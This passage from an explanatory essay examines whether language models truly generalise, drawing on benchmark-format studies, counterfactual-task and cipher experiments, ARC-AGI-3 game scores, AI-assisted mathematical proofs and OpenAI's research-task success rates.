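A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy over older models at the same C. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

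Next they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested again. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the format of the questions. HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC Challenge (school science, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) are usually scored by the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the options, and the model picks one. The team ran all three tests both ways.

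| Test | Newer models' lead, answers scored as continuations | Lead with options listed | Lead with options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Under 1 point | 7 points | Under 1 point |
| ARC Challenge | Under 1 point | 12 points | Under 2 points |
| HellaSwag | Under 2 points | 11 points | Under 1 point |

Both formats had the same questions and right answers, so the newer models led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more science. Recasting several tests in one format can make a model look better on all of them when it has learned only the format. This affects any count of the tasks a model can do, and could also raise the correlations behind a general factor.

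Comparing models after 100,000 practice examples each shows how much of a lead practice explains, but not which model would learn a new task from ten examples. Models that perform equally well after heavy practice can differ greatly on new tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes 14 models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Eight of them were almost indistinguishable on the kinds of experiment they had practised but far apart on 18 new ones. All 14 beat the best untuned model on practised experiments, but only three did so on new ones.

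### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A researcher can also change a task slightly, so that the method stays the same but remembered answers become wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks. They treated each task as a function from inputs to outputs under a set of conditions, and changed the conditions. For example, someone who understands carrying can add 45 and 38 both in ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is 83, and in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten and the answer is 84.

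A model might fail only because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to check for this. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. These are some of the results for GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
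| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the new condition correctly but still did much worse. On chess, its accuracy fell almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but on logic it kept most of its accuracy. Accuracy also depended on how common the condition was. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, even though 9 is closer to 10.

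Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some transferable skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. They acknowledge that the changed versions may be harder in themselves. People might do worse on them too, at least when pressed for time. Chollet similarly notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program following one of the simplest possible rules.

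The experiment also produced evidence that GPT-4 could adapt. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this was still below its 99.9 per cent in base 10. By Chollet's standard, though, a gain of 50 points from 16 examples is efficient learning, even if the examples spelled out the steps. These scores are now out of date, since they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

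### Probable and improbable answers

A model trained to predict text might do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with simple ciphers, among other tasks. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, while a shift of 2 is rare.

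GPT-4 was tested on decoding sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, which are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. It got less than 3 per cent right with any other shift. Counting back two places is no harder than counting back three, so GPT-4 cannot have been using a general method. It also formed words from the first letters of the words in a list 76 per cent of the time, but from the second letters only 3 per cent of the time, although it could spell the listed words almost perfectly in a separate test.

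The answer's own probability mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule,

p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) × p(answer).

For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so the second factor, the answer's probability as English text, makes no difference. But a model that is unsure of the letters can give a higher probability to a wrong answer that is more fluent. Suppose it gives the right answer a first factor of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.2. If the second factor is ten times as large for the wrong answer, the right answer's probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 2), or 23 per cent.

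The effect shrank in a model trained to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a preview of OpenAI's o1. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed words from the second letters of other words with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

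Some of the difference between common and rare versions of a task returned on harder tests. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of two of the five tasks, even where it got nearly everything right. Reasoning thus gave o1 a much more general method, which it could apply to an uncommon cipher shift or an unusual acronym, but less reliably when the answer was unlikely text.

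### Games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of visual puzzles called ARC, which need very little acquired knowledge. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it measures experience within the game, which is part of E (experience) in Chollet's formula.

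Earlier in 2026, the best language models could hardly play these games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly worked out the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9 per cent, with OpenAI's own set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In one run with that set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline came from tests with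 about 500 members of the public.

This is the strongest direct evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but would need many more attempts than people. The software around a model clearly affects its score, since OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, one of which retained the model's reasoning. But Astra's 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up is far above GPT-5.5's score.

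The games in this test are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them. It may still have practised the task, since ARC Prize publishes similar games and does not report how much practice Astra had with anything like them. Developers can also prepare for the public games directly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system, Tycho, that scored 100 per cent on them in July 2026 by building a working model of each game and testing it against what happened. Some of the credit for such a result belongs to the system's designers.

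ARC Prize calls Astra's score meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, both of which most work outside games lacks.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics offer a different kind of evidence, because their answers cannot be in the training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean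 and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives a faster algorithm for a logic problem that many computer scientists had assumed would take exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI has also published new results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

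Neither item contamination nor anything like Chollet's table of stored situations can explain these results. They include the proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years, and no collection of solved problems contains a near match for that proof. Models that could only recite what they had seen, or make small changes to it, could not have produced these results. In Chollet's terms, the models have at least broad generalisation within mathematics.

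Although the theorem was new, there was task contamination, because the models had already trained on proving an enormous number of theorems. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, and they can use a proof-checking program to score as many attempts as they like. The results are therefore evidence of what a model can do in a field after a great deal of practice. They don't show that it would quickly learn a task where practice is scarce or answers are hard to check, such as deciding which of two research projects is more promising.

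A proof of one famous conjecture shows that models can succeed on open problems, but we would need a list of all their attempts, including failures, to know how often they do. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5's help with research, it acknowledged that they were curated and "not a systematic sample". People also contributed in some cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The core of the 3-SAT algorithm is clearer evidence of what a model can do alone.

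### Uneven results in AI research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives success rates for a broader sample of work. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

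Both kinds of task come from one company's research and involve software, which models are trained on heavily. If one ability determined success on every task, a gap this large between the two rates would mean the second kind of task was much harder. It may be, because code that serves models has to work with a large system that the agent may not know, while monitoring a training run often means looking for familiar signs of trouble. The figures cannot show whether the gap comes from difficulty or lack of practice. People's skills are uneven too, and a good mathematician may be a poor programmer without being slow to learn.

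The doubling since March doesn't measure adaptability either, because it could have come from newer models, more training on such tasks or better tools. None of these would show that a single model had learned a new job from a little experience. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give one fixed model an unfamiliar system to work on and record how much experience it needed before its success rate rose, much as ARC Prize counts actions in a game.
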